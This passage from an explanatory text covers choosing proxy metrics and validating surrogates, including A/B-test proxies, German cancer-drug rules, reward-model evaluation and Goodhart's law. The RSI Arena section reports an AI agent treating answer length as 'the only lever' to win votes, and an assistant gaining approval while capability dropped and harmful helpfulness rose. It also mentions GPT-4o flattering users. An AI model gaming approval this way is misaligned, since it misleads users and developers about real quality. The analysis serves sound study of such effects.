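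The result of such an experiment also applies only to coaching. Getting researchers to test their ideas earlier could raise ratings by the same amount but affect outcomes quite differently. To learn whether a rise in the rating generally goes with a rise in the outcome, the laboratory would need many experiments on different changes. It could then plot each experiment as a point, with the change's effect on the rating on the horizontal axis and its effect on the outcome on the vertical axis.

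Few research laboratories have enough experiments for such a plot, but large online companies run hundreds of A/B tests. These companies also want a quick measure whose changes predict the outcome they care about, such as whether people still use the product a year later, because they have to decide whether to launch a feature before they can observe that outcome.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

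A good proxy for this purpose must respond to the same changes as the outcome, and an experiment of ordinary size must be able to measure its response. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two requirements in one number, which they call proxy quality. It is the correlation, across experiments, between the measured effect on the proxy and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

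proxy quality = *ρ* / √(1 + noise variance / true-effect variance)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and those on the outcome. The noise variance is how much the measured effect on the proxy would vary if the company repeated an experiment with different people. The true-effect variance is how much the true effect on the proxy varies from one experiment to another.

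Suppose a proxy's true effects have a correlation of 0.8 with the true effects on the outcome, but its noise variance is three times its true-effect variance. Its quality is then 0.8/√4, or 0.40. A second proxy has a correlation of only 0.5, but its noise variance is a quarter of its true-effect variance, so its quality is 0.5/√1.25, or 0.45. The second proxy is the better choice even though it is less closely related to the outcome.

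That choice depends on the size of the experiment, because noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of people. With about one and a half times as many people, the two proxies would be equally good. With twelve times as many, the noisier proxy would have a quality of 0.72 and the other 0.49, so the company should switch to the noisier one. A company that runs experiments of very different sizes may therefore need different proxies for them.

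Proxy quality can also be converted into a chance of making the right decision. If the effects follow a normal distribution and average zero across experiments, the formula given earlier for random pairs also gives the chance that the measured proxy effect and the true outcome effect have the same sign. This is about 63% at a quality of 0.40, 65% at 0.45 and 75% at 0.72. In the remaining cases the signs differ, either by chance or because the change actually moves the proxy and the outcome in opposite directions.

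Tripuraneni and colleagues extend the method to weighted combinations of proxies. Choosing the weights has the same form as choosing investments for the best return relative to risk. A company gains little by giving heavy weight to two proxies with the same errors, much as an investor gains little from two shares that always move together. The best weights again depend on the experiment's size. Proxies that are noisy but closely related to the outcome get more weight in large experiments.

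They tried this on 307 A/B tests from an industrial recommendation system, using three proxies that in-house experts had picked. They calculated the weights from three-quarters of the tests and evaluated them on the remaining quarter, repeating this until each quarter had been used for evaluation. One criterion, the proxy score, is the number of tests in which the proxy and the long-term outcome both changed significantly in the same direction, minus the number in which they changed significantly in opposite directions, with the result then scaled. Sensitivity is the share of tests in which the proxy changed significantly in either direction.

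| | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Combination chosen by an earlier method | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Expert-picked proxy 1 | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Expert-picked proxy 2 | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Expert-picked proxy 3 | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

The most sensitive proxy predicted the long-term outcome poorly, and proxy 3 was nearly useless, although experts had thought it relevant. The new combination had the best score and quality, but its lead over the earlier method is small and has no reported margin of error. The score also compares each proxy with a noisy measurement of the long-term outcome. Under the assumptions above, even the new combination, with a quality of 0.302, would get the direction of the long-term outcome right only about 60% of the time.

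### Errors shared by the proxy and the outcome

The formula requires the correlation between true effects, which nobody observes. The correlation between measured effects can be a misleading substitute because a company usually measures the proxy and the outcome on the same people. If the group that sees a new feature happens to include more enthusiastic customers, clicks and profits will both look higher in that group even if the feature did nothing. The measured effects on clicks and profits would therefore be correlated even across a hundred experiments on features that had no effect.

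Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which the true effects on the two measures have a correlation of 0.2. They add noise that has twice the variance of the true effects and a correlation of 0.7 between the measures, which raises the correlation between the measured effects to about 0.53. They exaggerated the example for clarity, but in their real tests the noise in many proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term outcome. Their method uses a statistical model to separate variation in the true effects from noise. The model assumes that past and future experiments come from the same population, which would not hold if a company began testing a new kind of change.

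A company can avoid the shared error without a model by randomly splitting the customers in each experiment into two halves. It measures the effect on the proxy in one half and on the outcome in the other, then swaps the halves and repeats. An unusual number of enthusiasts in one half doesn't affect the estimate from the other, so any remaining correlation across experiments must come from the true effects. Each estimate is noisier, however, because it uses only half the customers.

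Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, used this split to compare 69 candidate proxies across 262 experiments from a consumer platform. The outcome was profit during the experiment and the following four weeks. Even with a median of 2.25 million customers in each group, only about 10% of the variation in measured profit effects came from true effects, and the uncertainty range for that figure included zero.

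He also measured how much using the same customers to measure both a proxy and profit can exaggerate the proxy's value. He used half of the experiments to score the candidates and the other half to calculate the average profit effect of launching every change that significantly moved a given candidate. The "reward" was the rank correlation between the candidates' scores and those profit effects. For a simple uncorrected score, the reward was 0.562 when the launch decision and the profit were measured on the same customers, and 0.249 when they were measured on different customers. With shared customers, the same chance events that made a proxy look significant also made the launches look profitable.

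### The dispute over removing shared error

Researchers at Google, Netflix and Booking have developed methods that estimate the shared error and remove it. All sides of the dispute accept that this brings the estimated relation between true effects closer to the truth on average. Provenzano argues that it can still make a company choose worse proxies, because the company needs to rank them correctly and may not need accurate numbers.

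He argues that the shared error is large when customers who score highly on the proxy also score highly on the outcome, so it is a form of individual-level association. If proxies with a strong individual-level association also tend to have a strong relation between true effects, the shared error increases the better proxies' advantage over the others.

Suppose the true effects on proxy A have a covariance of 1.0 with the true effects on the outcome, and those on proxy B have a covariance of 0.8. (Covariance is correlation before dividing by the two standard deviations.) The shared error adds 1.0 for A and 0.4 for B, so the company would expect to observe 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the shared error restores the correct values of 1.0 and 0.8, but it also reduces the gap between A and B from 0.8 to 0.2. It doesn't reduce the chance error from having few experiments. If that error gives the gap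 a standard deviation of 0.4, the company ranks A above B about 98% of the time without the correction and 69% of the time with it. The company would need sixteen times as many experiments to make the corrected ranking as dependable as the uncorrected one.

If the shared errors were swapped, the company would expect to observe 1.4 for A and 1.8 for B, and more experiments would not put them in the right order until it removed the error. According to Provenzano, Netflix's researchers have this kind of situation in mind. Customers who click a lot also buy a lot, but a misleading headline can raise clicks and lower purchases. The shared error would then be large, and the true effects on clicks and purchases would be weakly, perhaps negatively, related.

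Part of the dispute therefore depends on a fact that a company can check. On Provenzano's platform, ranking the proxies by shared error gave a similar order to ranking them by the relation measured on separate halves, with a rank correlation of 0.65. However, 55 of the 69 proxies were combinations of 14 basic measures. Among those 14 alone, the rank correlation was 0.50, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.90.

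In simulations based on the platform's data, the uncorrected method put a random pair of proxies in the right order 82% of the time. One method that removed all the shared error was right 64% of the time, even though the simulation supplied the exact amount to remove. A milder method, which adjusted only for ordinary noise in the proxy, had the highest accuracy, at 85%. When Provenzano rebuilt the simulation without any shared error, the uncorrected method's accuracy fell to 60%, below that of nearly all the corrections.

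The real experiments broadly agreed with the simulations. The uncorrected method had a reward of 0.249, compared with about 0.125 for the two strongest corrections. For six of the seven methods he compared with the uncorrected one, the simulation had correctly predicted whether the method would do better or worse. But none of the individual differences was statistically significant. All the real results come from one platform, and a few experiments with unusually large effects dominated the comparison so heavily that the 262 experiments carried about as much information as ten equally influential ones.

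Removing the shared error becomes more attractive as outcomes become more reliable and experiments more numerous. In the simulations, one method that removes all of it overtook the uncorrected ranking at 262 experiments when 60% of the variation in measured outcome effects was real, and at 50 experiments when 95% was. At 10%, the platform's own figure, it had not caught up by 1,000 experiments. Provenzano's reconstruction suggests that the Netflix researchers tested their method on simulated data in which at least 97% of the variation was real, so both sides may be right about the conditions they studied. He did not test the full model of Tripuraneni and colleagues. Their favourable result on 307 tests doesn't show how much the correction itself helped, because their method also adapts the weights to each experiment's size.

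The hypothetical laboratory has one rating and wants to know whether raising it improves the outcome. An uncorrected correlation can't show this, because it could be well above zero even if none of the changes had any effect. Leaving the shared error in might be reasonable if the laboratory were instead choosing the best of 69 possible ratings, so the purpose of the comparison matters more here than the choice of method.

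The laboratory can easily keep the errors separate. It rates all 600 proposals but runs only 120, so it can measure a change's effect on ratings with the 480 it doesn't run and the effect on outcomes with the 120 it does. It should keep each team's proposals on the same side of the split, since they are likely to share strengths and faults. The main obstacle is still the small number of experiments. Even with 20 noiseless experiments, a correlation of 0.3 between the effects on ratings and the effects on outcomes would have a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.66, so the laboratory will probably have to test its most important changes one by one.

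### AI models retrained on people's votes

A developer can try to raise an AI model's rating by retraining it on people's votes, then measure whether anything else improves. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with ten assistants in September and October 2026. Ten AI agents, among them GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each spent up to six days turning the same unfinished NVIDIA model into an assistant, with no human choosing the data or writing the training code. People then put questions to two unnamed assistants at a time and voted for the better answer. In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own assistant, with the questions and answers, and had three more days to improve it.

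The researchers also tested the assistants on benchmarks. They summarised 12 of these as a progress score, with the unfinished model at 0% and NVIDIA's own finished version at 100%. After the first stage, the progress scores and human ratings of the ten assistants had a rank correlation of 0.73, or 0.72 when the ratings were adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. After the second stage, the adjusted correlation was 0.30. The changes in the two measures between the stages had a correlation of −0.19.

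Eight of the ten assistants gained on NVIDIA's version in the adjusted human ratings, but the median change in benchmark progress was only two percentage points. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 172 rating points, which raised its expected share of votes against NVIDIA's version from 23% to 45%, and its benchmark progress rose by four points. The one trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 rating points, but its benchmark progress fell by 18 points. Its score for giving useful help with harmful requests also rose, from 2.6 to 24.5. A developer relying on the first-stage correlation of 0.73 would have expected this better-liked version to be more capable and would have had no warning about its safety.

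The figure of −0.19 is still weak evidence that approval and capability move independently. With ten assistants, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.5. Huang and colleagues point out that a correlation in a sample this small must exceed about 0.65 in size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Benchmark progress also changed so little for most assistants that there was little for the ratings to track, a problem similar to range restriction. Much of the MiniMax-trained assistant's decline came from formatting. In one science test, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the final line that the scoring program reads, so the benchmark may have missed correct answers.

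Answer length explains part of the rise in ratings. In the first stage, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that chose a winner. Nobody told the agents this, but one of them concluded from the votes that length was "the only lever" and encouraged its assistant to write more. The DeepSeek-trained assistant's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The reported gains are already adjusted for length, though the adjustment may not remove the whole effect. Length and quality are also hard to separate here, since a 61-token answer may leave out something the user needed. Length does not explain all the results, however. The assistant trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 rating points with answers of about the same length as before, and the Astra-trained one kept its position while its median answer shrank from 519 tokens to 305.

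The study can't show what the votes themselves contributed, because every agent also received extra time and computing. A fairer test would give some agents the same extra resources but no votes. It could also give others votes with the winners shuffled, to show how much of the improvement came from seeing real users' questions. The second stage had different voters and questions, but NVIDIA's version took part in both stages and provided a common reference.

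### Testing a reward model by training with it

Developers often train a model on the scores of a preference model, also called a reward model, instead of on votes directly. They can evaluate the preference model by checking how often it agrees with votes left out of its training data. An intervention-level test takes more resources, because developers have to train a language model with the preference model and measure the result.

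Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did both in a project called Preference Proxy Evaluations, described in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping everything else the same, and collected 12,190 votes on the results. The best copy scored 1,216 and the original model scored 1,178, which means the best copy would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, but their confidence intervals overlapped with the original's. The researchers had chosen popular reward models that did well on an existing benchmark, RewardBench. Among these nine, reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to give slightly worse results after training.

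Some checks that take little compute predicted the results much better than others. The best predictor was how often a reward model picked the answer that a person had preferred, especially on the type of question where it did worst. How closely a reward model's ranking of 20 existing language models matched people's ranking had almost no relation to the result of training with it. A reward model can get such a ranking right by averaging over thousands of answers, while training uses its judgement of individual answers, including the bad ones.

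Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the final votes. That figure comes from nine reward models, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many checks against the same nine results, which tends to overstate the correlation for the best check. The votes themselves measured human preference, so an assistant that had learned to flatter users could have done well in them, as GPT-4o did in OpenAI's A/B test.

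*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measured results mostly on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. It used reward models in two ways. In the first, a language model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model chose one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. Choosing among existing answers depends on item-level agreement, which the benchmark measures.

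Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train a language model, and the benchmark scores predicted the results much less well. Low scores identified some of the worst reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good results, provided that they suited the model in training. Reward models that were built from a different starting model, or had learned from a different kind of question, often gave much worse results even if they scored near the top of the benchmark. The researchers therefore advise developers to copy the method behind a high-scoring reward model and rebuild it for their own system, instead of using the finished one.

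## Deciding how much agreement is enough and how much weight to give

The laboratory sets its threshold for using the ratings before it opens the results, so it has to decide in advance what it would do with a correlation of 0.30. The staff ratings would fall far short of the threshold that German health assessors use. The laboratory can justify a much lower one, because choosing proposals by rating only has to work better than choosing them by lottery.

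### The German rule for surrogates

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) assesses whether new treatments help patients more than existing ones. Cancer trials often have results on progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumour grows or the patient dies, long before they can show whether a drug extends life. IQWiG's *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) proposed a rule for deciding when an earlier measure like this, called a surrogate, can stand in for overall survival, based on the correlation across trials between a treatment's effects on the two.

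The surrogate passes if the lower limit of the correlation's 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85, and it fails if the upper limit is below 0.7. Otherwise, its validity is unclear. With 20 trials, Fisher's formula gives an observed correlation of 0.95 a lower limit of about 0.88, which is high enough to pass. The lower limit for an observed correlation of 0.90 is only about 0.76. The surrogate fails only if the observed correlation is below about 0.37, so its validity is unclear for most correlations between 0.37 and 0.95.

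IQWiG grades each study before it considers the correlation the study found. It checks, for example, whether the researchers searched for trials systematically and kept to one disease and one kind of treatment. The best studies can support "proof" that a drug helps patients. Weaker ones can support at most an "indication" or a "hint", and the weakest support nothing. IQWiG examined 21 studies of surrogates in colon and breast cancer and put all of them in the lowest grade. Two had found a high correlation for disease-free survival in early colon cancer, but IQWiG did not accept that as proof.

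The sample size in Fisher's formula has to be the number of trials, not the number of patients. *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* (Simon, Ligtvoet and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation between progression-free and overall survival that is above 0.9 at the patient level but only 0.75 at the trial level. The paper gives the trial-level figure an interval from 0.74 to 0.76, which is what the formula produces for its 8,065 patients. For its 21 treatment comparisons, the interval would run from 0.47 to 0.89. The verdict is "unclear" either way, but the same mistake could let a surrogate with a slightly higher correlation pass. The laboratory could make a similar mistake if it counted four ratings of each of its 120 proposals as 480 results instead of 120.

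### The surrogate threshold effect

If the verdict is unclear, a drug can still qualify by having a large enough effect on the surrogate. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets analysts confidently predict some effect on the final outcome. To find it, they plot each past trial's effect on survival against its effect on the surrogate, fit a line, and draw a band around the line that should contain 95% of new trials. Where the effect on the surrogate is small, the band includes trials with no survival benefit. The threshold is the point where the band stops including such trials.

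IQWiG requires the whole 95% confidence interval for the new drug's effect to lie beyond this threshold. If only the narrower 80% interval does, IQWiG allows a weaker conclusion.

Lux, Böhme and colleagues (2019), in *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*, calculated the threshold for one type of advanced breast cancer from 16 trials. They measured each effect as a hazard ratio, which is the rate of death, or of tumour growth or death, under the new treatment divided by the rate under the comparison treatment. The trial-level correlation was 0.72, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.90, so the surrogate's validity was unclear. The threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.60, so a new drug would have to reduce the rate of tumour growth or death by more than 40%, even at the unfavourable end of its confidence interval.

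Only one of the 16 trials met that standard: BOLERO-2, which tested the drug everolimus. Its hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.45 (interval 0.38 to 0.54). The hazard ratio for death alone was 0.89 (interval 0.73 to 1.10), so the trial did not establish the survival benefit that the threshold would have predicted, though the drug may still have extended life a little. Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, suggest that the measured delay in progression may have been too large, because the analysis stopped following some patients who had side effects.

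The threshold also depends on which trials the analysts include. It ranged from 0.45 to 0.86 when Lux and colleagues analysed subsets of the 16 trials, and they could not calculate a threshold for the ten trials that included previously treated patients.

### Objections to the cut-offs

Kemp and Prasad call IQWiG's cut-offs arbitrary but useful as a rule of thumb. Gillhaus, Goertz and colleagues, in *Surrogatvalidierung durch Korrelation und Surrogate Threshold Effect*, explain that the 0.85 cut-off was meant to allow for chance error around a true correlation of 0.9, but that nobody showed how 0.85 follows from 0.9. The rule also applies 0.85 to the lower confidence limit, which makes it much stricter. A surrogate with a true correlation of 0.9 has less than a 6% chance of passing with five trials, and less than 60% even with 100. In a submission to the German authorities for the melanoma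 drug dabrafenib, the company reported a correlation of 0.95 but still fell short because the lower limit was 0.83.

Gillhaus and colleagues worked for Pfizer and a medical services company. Buch and Schönstein (2025), who work for Boehringer Ingelheim, reached similar conclusions from simulations in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*. Drug companies would benefit from an easier rule. Anyone can check the calculations, but showing that the rule is hard to pass doesn't show that it is too strict. Kemp and Prasad describe 36 cancer drugs approved on the basis of surrogates between 2004 and 2008. After a median of 4.4 years, trials had shown that five extended life and had failed to show a survival benefit for 18. The effect of the other 13 on survival was still unknown.

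Most other agencies do not set a number, and Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues (2025) report no international consensus on a minimum in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises on methods of validation, while guidance for the European Union's joint assessments also treats 0.85 as a high correlation. The US Food and Drug Administration can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. IQWiG's current handbook, *General Methods Version 8.0* (2025), keeps the same approach but does not repeat the cut-offs in its section on surrogates.

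*A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints* (Cooper, Tappenden and colleagues, 2020) used a looser scale alongside the German one. A trial-level correlation of 0.65 counts as "good" on the looser scale if the patient-level correlation is equally strong, but a precisely measured 0.65 is grounds for rejection under the German rule. Many studies don't report enough to apply the German rule. Of the 63 analyses reviewed, only 40% gave a confidence interval and only four gave a surrogate threshold effect.

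Some surrogates meet the strict standard. Taylor and colleagues report that treatment effects on the yearly decline in kidney function explain 97% of the variation in treatment effects on serious kidney outcomes, with an interval from 82% to 100%. The equivalent correlation is about 0.98, with a lower limit of about 0.91.

### Why an allocation can use a lower threshold

The staff ratings would fail the German rule outright, because the upper limit of their correlation is 0.45. But a surrogate in a drug assessment replaces the outcome, and if it misleads the assessors, patients may take a harmful or useless drug for years before anyone finds out. In 2008, US regulators approved bevacizumab for a type of breast cancer because it delayed progression by 5.9 months. Kemp and Prasad report that later studies found no gain in survival or quality of life and substantially more toxicity, and the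 approval ended in 2011.

The laboratory will fund 60 proposals whether or not it uses the ratings. It will run each one at full scale and measure the result, so the ratings don't replace the outcome. If the ratings are useless, the laboratory gets roughly the results of a lottery and has wasted the staff's time.

A drug assessment also needs a reliable answer about one drug, while the laboratory can accept many individual mistakes. At a correlation of 0.30, a proposal's rating would have to be more than six standard deviations above average for the 95% prediction band for its outcome to lie entirely above the pool average, and no proposal will ever be rated that high. Yet the average outcome of the 60 top-rated proposals would almost certainly exceed the pool average, because the errors in the individual predictions would largely cancel out.

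This argument applies only while the laboratory uses the ratings to choose among finished proposals. If it used the ratings alone to judge a new way of working or to train an AI system, the ratings would replace the outcome, and the laboratory would need intervention-level agreement closer to the German standard.

### How much selection gains

The gain from choosing by rating follows from the line that relates ratings to outcomes. If a proposal's rating is *z* standard deviations above average, its expected outcome is *r* × *z* standard deviations above average. The laboratory can average this over the proposals it selects:

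gain per funded run = *r* × *i* × *σ*

Here *i* is the selection intensity, the average of *z* among the selected proposals, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the top tenth begins 1.28 standard deviations above average and has an intensity of 1.755. The gain per run is then 0.53 outcome standard deviations at a correlation of 0.30, and 0.22 at the lower confidence limit of 0.128.

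The laboratory then has to subtract the improvement it loses by having staff rate proposals. Suppose the time it takes to rate one proposal could instead have improved one run by 0.01 outcome standard deviations. The laboratory rates ten proposals for each one it funds, so it loses 0.10 standard deviations per funded run. The break-even correlation is this loss divided by the selection intensity, or 0.10/1.755 = 0.057. The ratings do better than a lottery only if the correlation is above that figure.

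| Share of proposals funded | Selection intensity | Gain at a correlation of 0.30 | Cost of rating per funded run | Break-even correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 0.798 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| One in five | 1.400 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.036 |
| One in ten | 1.755 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.057 |
| One in 100 | 2.665 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.375 |

A more selective laboratory gains more from each run, but it also pays for more ratings per run. At a correlation of 0.30, a laboratory that funded only one proposal in 100 would spend more on ratings than it gained from them. It would do better to screen the proposals quickly and rate only the most promising ones carefully.

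The break-even correlation is higher if the alternative is better than a lottery. Suppose the laboratory could test each idea on a small scale, at a cost of 0.20 per funded run, and the small tests had a correlation of 0.25 with the full outcome. The tests would gain 0.44 and leave 0.24 after costs, so the staff ratings would need a correlation of at least 0.19 to do as well. The observed correlation of 0.30 is high enough, but its lower limit of 0.13 isn't, so the ratings don't clearly beat the small tests even though they clearly beat a lottery.

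The formula also assumes that the relationship between ratings and outcomes stays linear among the best-rated proposals and that the scores are normally distributed. If many proposals share the maximum score, the staff can't identify the best tenth precisely, and the selection intensity falls. The laboratory can calculate the actual intensity from the 600 ratings before it sees any outcomes.

If ratings correlate negatively with later outcomes, selecting the top-rated candidates lowers the average outcome. With a correlation of −0.31, the figure Carrell and West found between student ratings and later results, the top-rated tenth would average 0.54 standard deviations below the pool's mean, and a more selective cutoff would make the loss larger.

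### Wrongly accepting or refusing a rating

With 120 results, the observed correlation can easily be above 0.057 by chance when the true correlation is below it, or the reverse. The laboratory could use a lenient gate, which accepts the ratings if the observed correlation is above 0.057, or a strict gate, which accepts them only if the lower confidence limit is above 0.057. The strict gate requires an observed correlation of about 0.234. The table gives the chance that each gate would accept the ratings.

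| True correlation | Gain per run after the cost of rating | Chance of passing the lenient gate | Chance of passing the strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.43 | Over 99% | 78% |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 94% | 35% |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 68% | 7% |
| 0 | −0.10 | 27% | Under 1% |
| −0.10 | −0.28 | 4% | Under 0.1% |

On these figures, the lenient gate looks better. It often accepts useless ratings, but using them loses only 0.10 per run. The strict gate would refuse ratings with a true correlation of 0.20 about two times in three, and each refusal would give up a gain of 0.25 per run. On these grounds alone, the laboratory would prefer the strict gate only if it believed useless ratings were much more common than useful ones.

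A wrong acceptance is harder to correct than a wrong refusal, and the table doesn't account for this. If the laboratory wrongly refuses to use the ratings, it keeps allocating by lottery and so keeps collecting outcomes for proposals of every rating. With 240 results, ratings with a true correlation of 0.20 would have a 61% chance of passing the strict gate. If it wrongly accepts the ratings, most of the new outcomes come from highly rated proposals, which makes the mistake harder to detect. The correlation may also fall once researchers know that the laboratory uses ratings to allocate runs.

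The laboratory therefore chooses the strict gate but gives the ratings a small role if the result is uncertain. Another organisation could reasonably choose the lenient gate, especially if it can measure outcomes quickly and drop a rating easily.

### Weight in proportion to agreement

Under the strict gate, an observed correlation of 0.23 would give the ratings no influence and 0.24 would give them full influence, although chance could easily account for the difference. The laboratory can avoid this jump by turning ratings into forecasts. The linear forecast with the smallest average squared error is the standardised rating multiplied by the correlation. If a proposal is rated two standard deviations above average, its forecast outcome is 0.60 standard deviations above average when the correlation is 0.30, 0.20 above when it is 0.10, and average when it is zero.

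Multiplying every rating by the same positive number doesn't change their order. If the laboratory ranked proposals by staff rating alone, it would fund the same 60 whether the correlation was 0.05 or 0.50. Proportional weighting matters only when the laboratory compares the forecast with something else, such as the cost of a run.

Suppose a proposal rated two standard deviations above average needs extra computing worth 0.40 outcome standard deviations, while an average-rated proposal needs none. If the rating has a weight of 0.30, the laboratory would choose the highly rated proposal, because its forecast advantage of 0.60 exceeds 0.40. With a weight of 0.13, the advantage is only 0.26, so the laboratory would choose the average-rated proposal.

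If the weight is more than twice the true correlation, the forecasts have larger squared errors than if the laboratory had ignored the ratings and predicted the average outcome for every proposal. A weight of 0.30 would therefore be worse than no weight if the true correlation were below 0.15, which the confidence interval does not rule out.

Using the lower limit as the weight guards against this and gives less influence to ratings with little evidence behind them. The loss of accuracy is also relatively small. If the true correlation is 0.30, a weight of 0.13 still achieves about two-thirds of the possible reduction in squared error.

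A less cautious method combines the new result with what the laboratory expected beforehand. The studies of student ratings and research ideas gave the laboratory reason to expect a weak correlation. If it had expected a correlation of about 0.1, with roughly a two-in-three chance that the true value was between 0 and 0.2, the combined estimate would be about 0.21.

### Combining the rating with other signals

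Regression sets the weights when the laboratory has several signals, and the weight of each depends on what it adds to the others. Suppose small-scale tests have a correlation of 0.40 with full-scale outcomes and 0.50 with the staff ratings. With every measure standardised, the weight of the ratings is

(0.30 − 0.50 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.13

and the weight of the tests is 0.33. The combined forecast has a correlation of about 0.42 with the outcome, compared with 0.40 for the tests alone. Adding the ratings would gain only 0.03 standard deviations per run, which is less than their cost of 0.10. If the laboratory already paid for the tests, it should stop rating proposals, even though the ratings beat a lottery comfortably.

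If the ratings and tests were unrelated to each other, the combined correlation would be 0.50, and the ratings would add 0.18 per run and be worth collecting. Before combining the two, the laboratory should therefore check whether the staff notice things that a small test misses.

Regression can also exaggerate how well the combined forecast works. If the laboratory fitted weights for ten useless signals to its 120 results, the combined forecast would typically correlate at about 0.29 with those same results. The laboratory should therefore use only a few signals and test the weights on outcomes from another lottery.

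The signals also need a common scale. If one reward signal in AI training varies twice as much as another, it has twice the influence when both have the same weight. An organisation should divide each signal by its standard deviation before setting the weights.

Capping the ratings limits the damage if the estimated weight turns out to be wrong. The laboratory could count any rating more than two standard deviations above average as exactly two, so that one extreme score can't decide the result alone. It could also assign some runs by lottery. If it first gave ten of its 60 runs to proposals drawn at random and then gave the other 50 to the best-rated remaining proposals, the average gain at a correlation of 0.30 would fall from 0.53 to about 0.46, but the laboratory would keep learning about proposals that the staff disliked.

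A company that trains a model on user approval can likewise cap how much approval counts toward the total reward. In OpenAI's April 2025 update, such a cap would have limited the influence of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings even if the company had overestimated their value.

### The laboratory's written gate

The laboratory puts the following in writing before it opens the 120 results:

1. The staff rating may influence only which finished proposals get a standard full-scale run. Any other use needs its own test.
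2. The test is Pearson's correlation between the average staff rating and the measured improvement across all 120 proposals drawn by lottery. Proposals that can't produce a working system count as no improvement. The 95% confidence interval treats proposals from the same team as related.
3. The alternative is a lottery. Rating costs 0.10 outcome standard deviations per funded run, so the break-even correlation is 0.057.
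4. If the lower confidence limit is above 0.057, the rating decides up to 50 of the 60 runs in the next round, and a lottery over all proposals decides the rest.
5. If the interval includes 0.057, the rating decides up to 20 runs, provided the observed correlation is itself above 0.057. Otherwise it decides none. The laboratory repeats the test when it has another 120 results from a lottery.
6. If the upper limit is below 0.057, the laboratory stops using the rating.
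7. The laboratory also calculates the correlation separately for human and AI proposals. If the upper limit for either source is below 0.057, it allocates that source's share of the runs by lottery.
8. When the laboratory weighs the rating against running costs, it multiplies the standardised rating by the lower confidence limit and counts scores beyond two standard deviations as two.
9. Permission to use the rating lasts for one round and lapses unless the laboratory tests the rating again.

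If the teams' results are independent enough for Fisher's interval to hold, the observed correlation of 0.30 has a lower limit of 0.13 and the rating passes. The laboratory then uses the rating to allocate 50 runs in the next round, giving it a weight of 0.13 when comparing it with costs. After subtracting the cost of rating, the laboratory can expect to gain about 0.36 standard deviations per run if the true correlation is 0.30, and about 0.09 if it is 0.13.

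## What happens when the rating becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that any statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The laboratory's correlation of 0.30 comes from 120 proposals that it drew by lottery, so the rating had no influence on which ones it ran. In the next round the rating will decide 50 of the 60 runs, and the correlation may not hold.

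Goodhart's law covers several problems. When the laboratory funds the highest-rated proposals, it picks ones that the staff happened to overrate (regressional). If it pushes hard enough for high ratings, it may get proposals unlike any it has tested (extremal). Researchers may also learn to write what the staff like (adversarial). *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, takes these names from Manheim and Garrabrant. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a causal form, in which someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the outcome, as coaching in proposal writing may do.

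### Selection and overrated proposals

In the top-rated tenth, ratings average 1.755 standard deviations above the pool's average. If ratings and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.30, about 0.16 of that is associated with better outcomes. The other 1.60 comes from factors unrelated to the outcome, such as a rater's generosity. The laboratory's forecast of a 0.53 gain already allows for this.

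Under a joint normal distribution, stricter selection never turns the gain into a loss. Even the top millionth would have an expected gain of 1.48 standard deviations. Range restriction does weaken the correlation within the selected group, from 0.13 in the top tenth to 0.08 in the top thousandth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this correlation approaches zero extremely slowly as selection becomes stricter.

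El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat a measure as the true value plus an error, and they vary how often extreme errors occur. If errors are normal, an item with an extreme score usually has both a high true value and a favourable error. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are much more common than under a normal distribution, an extreme score usually comes from an enormous error on an ordinary item. When the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the true values, the correlation between score and true value becomes negative among the top-scoring items. They call this the strong Goodhart's law.

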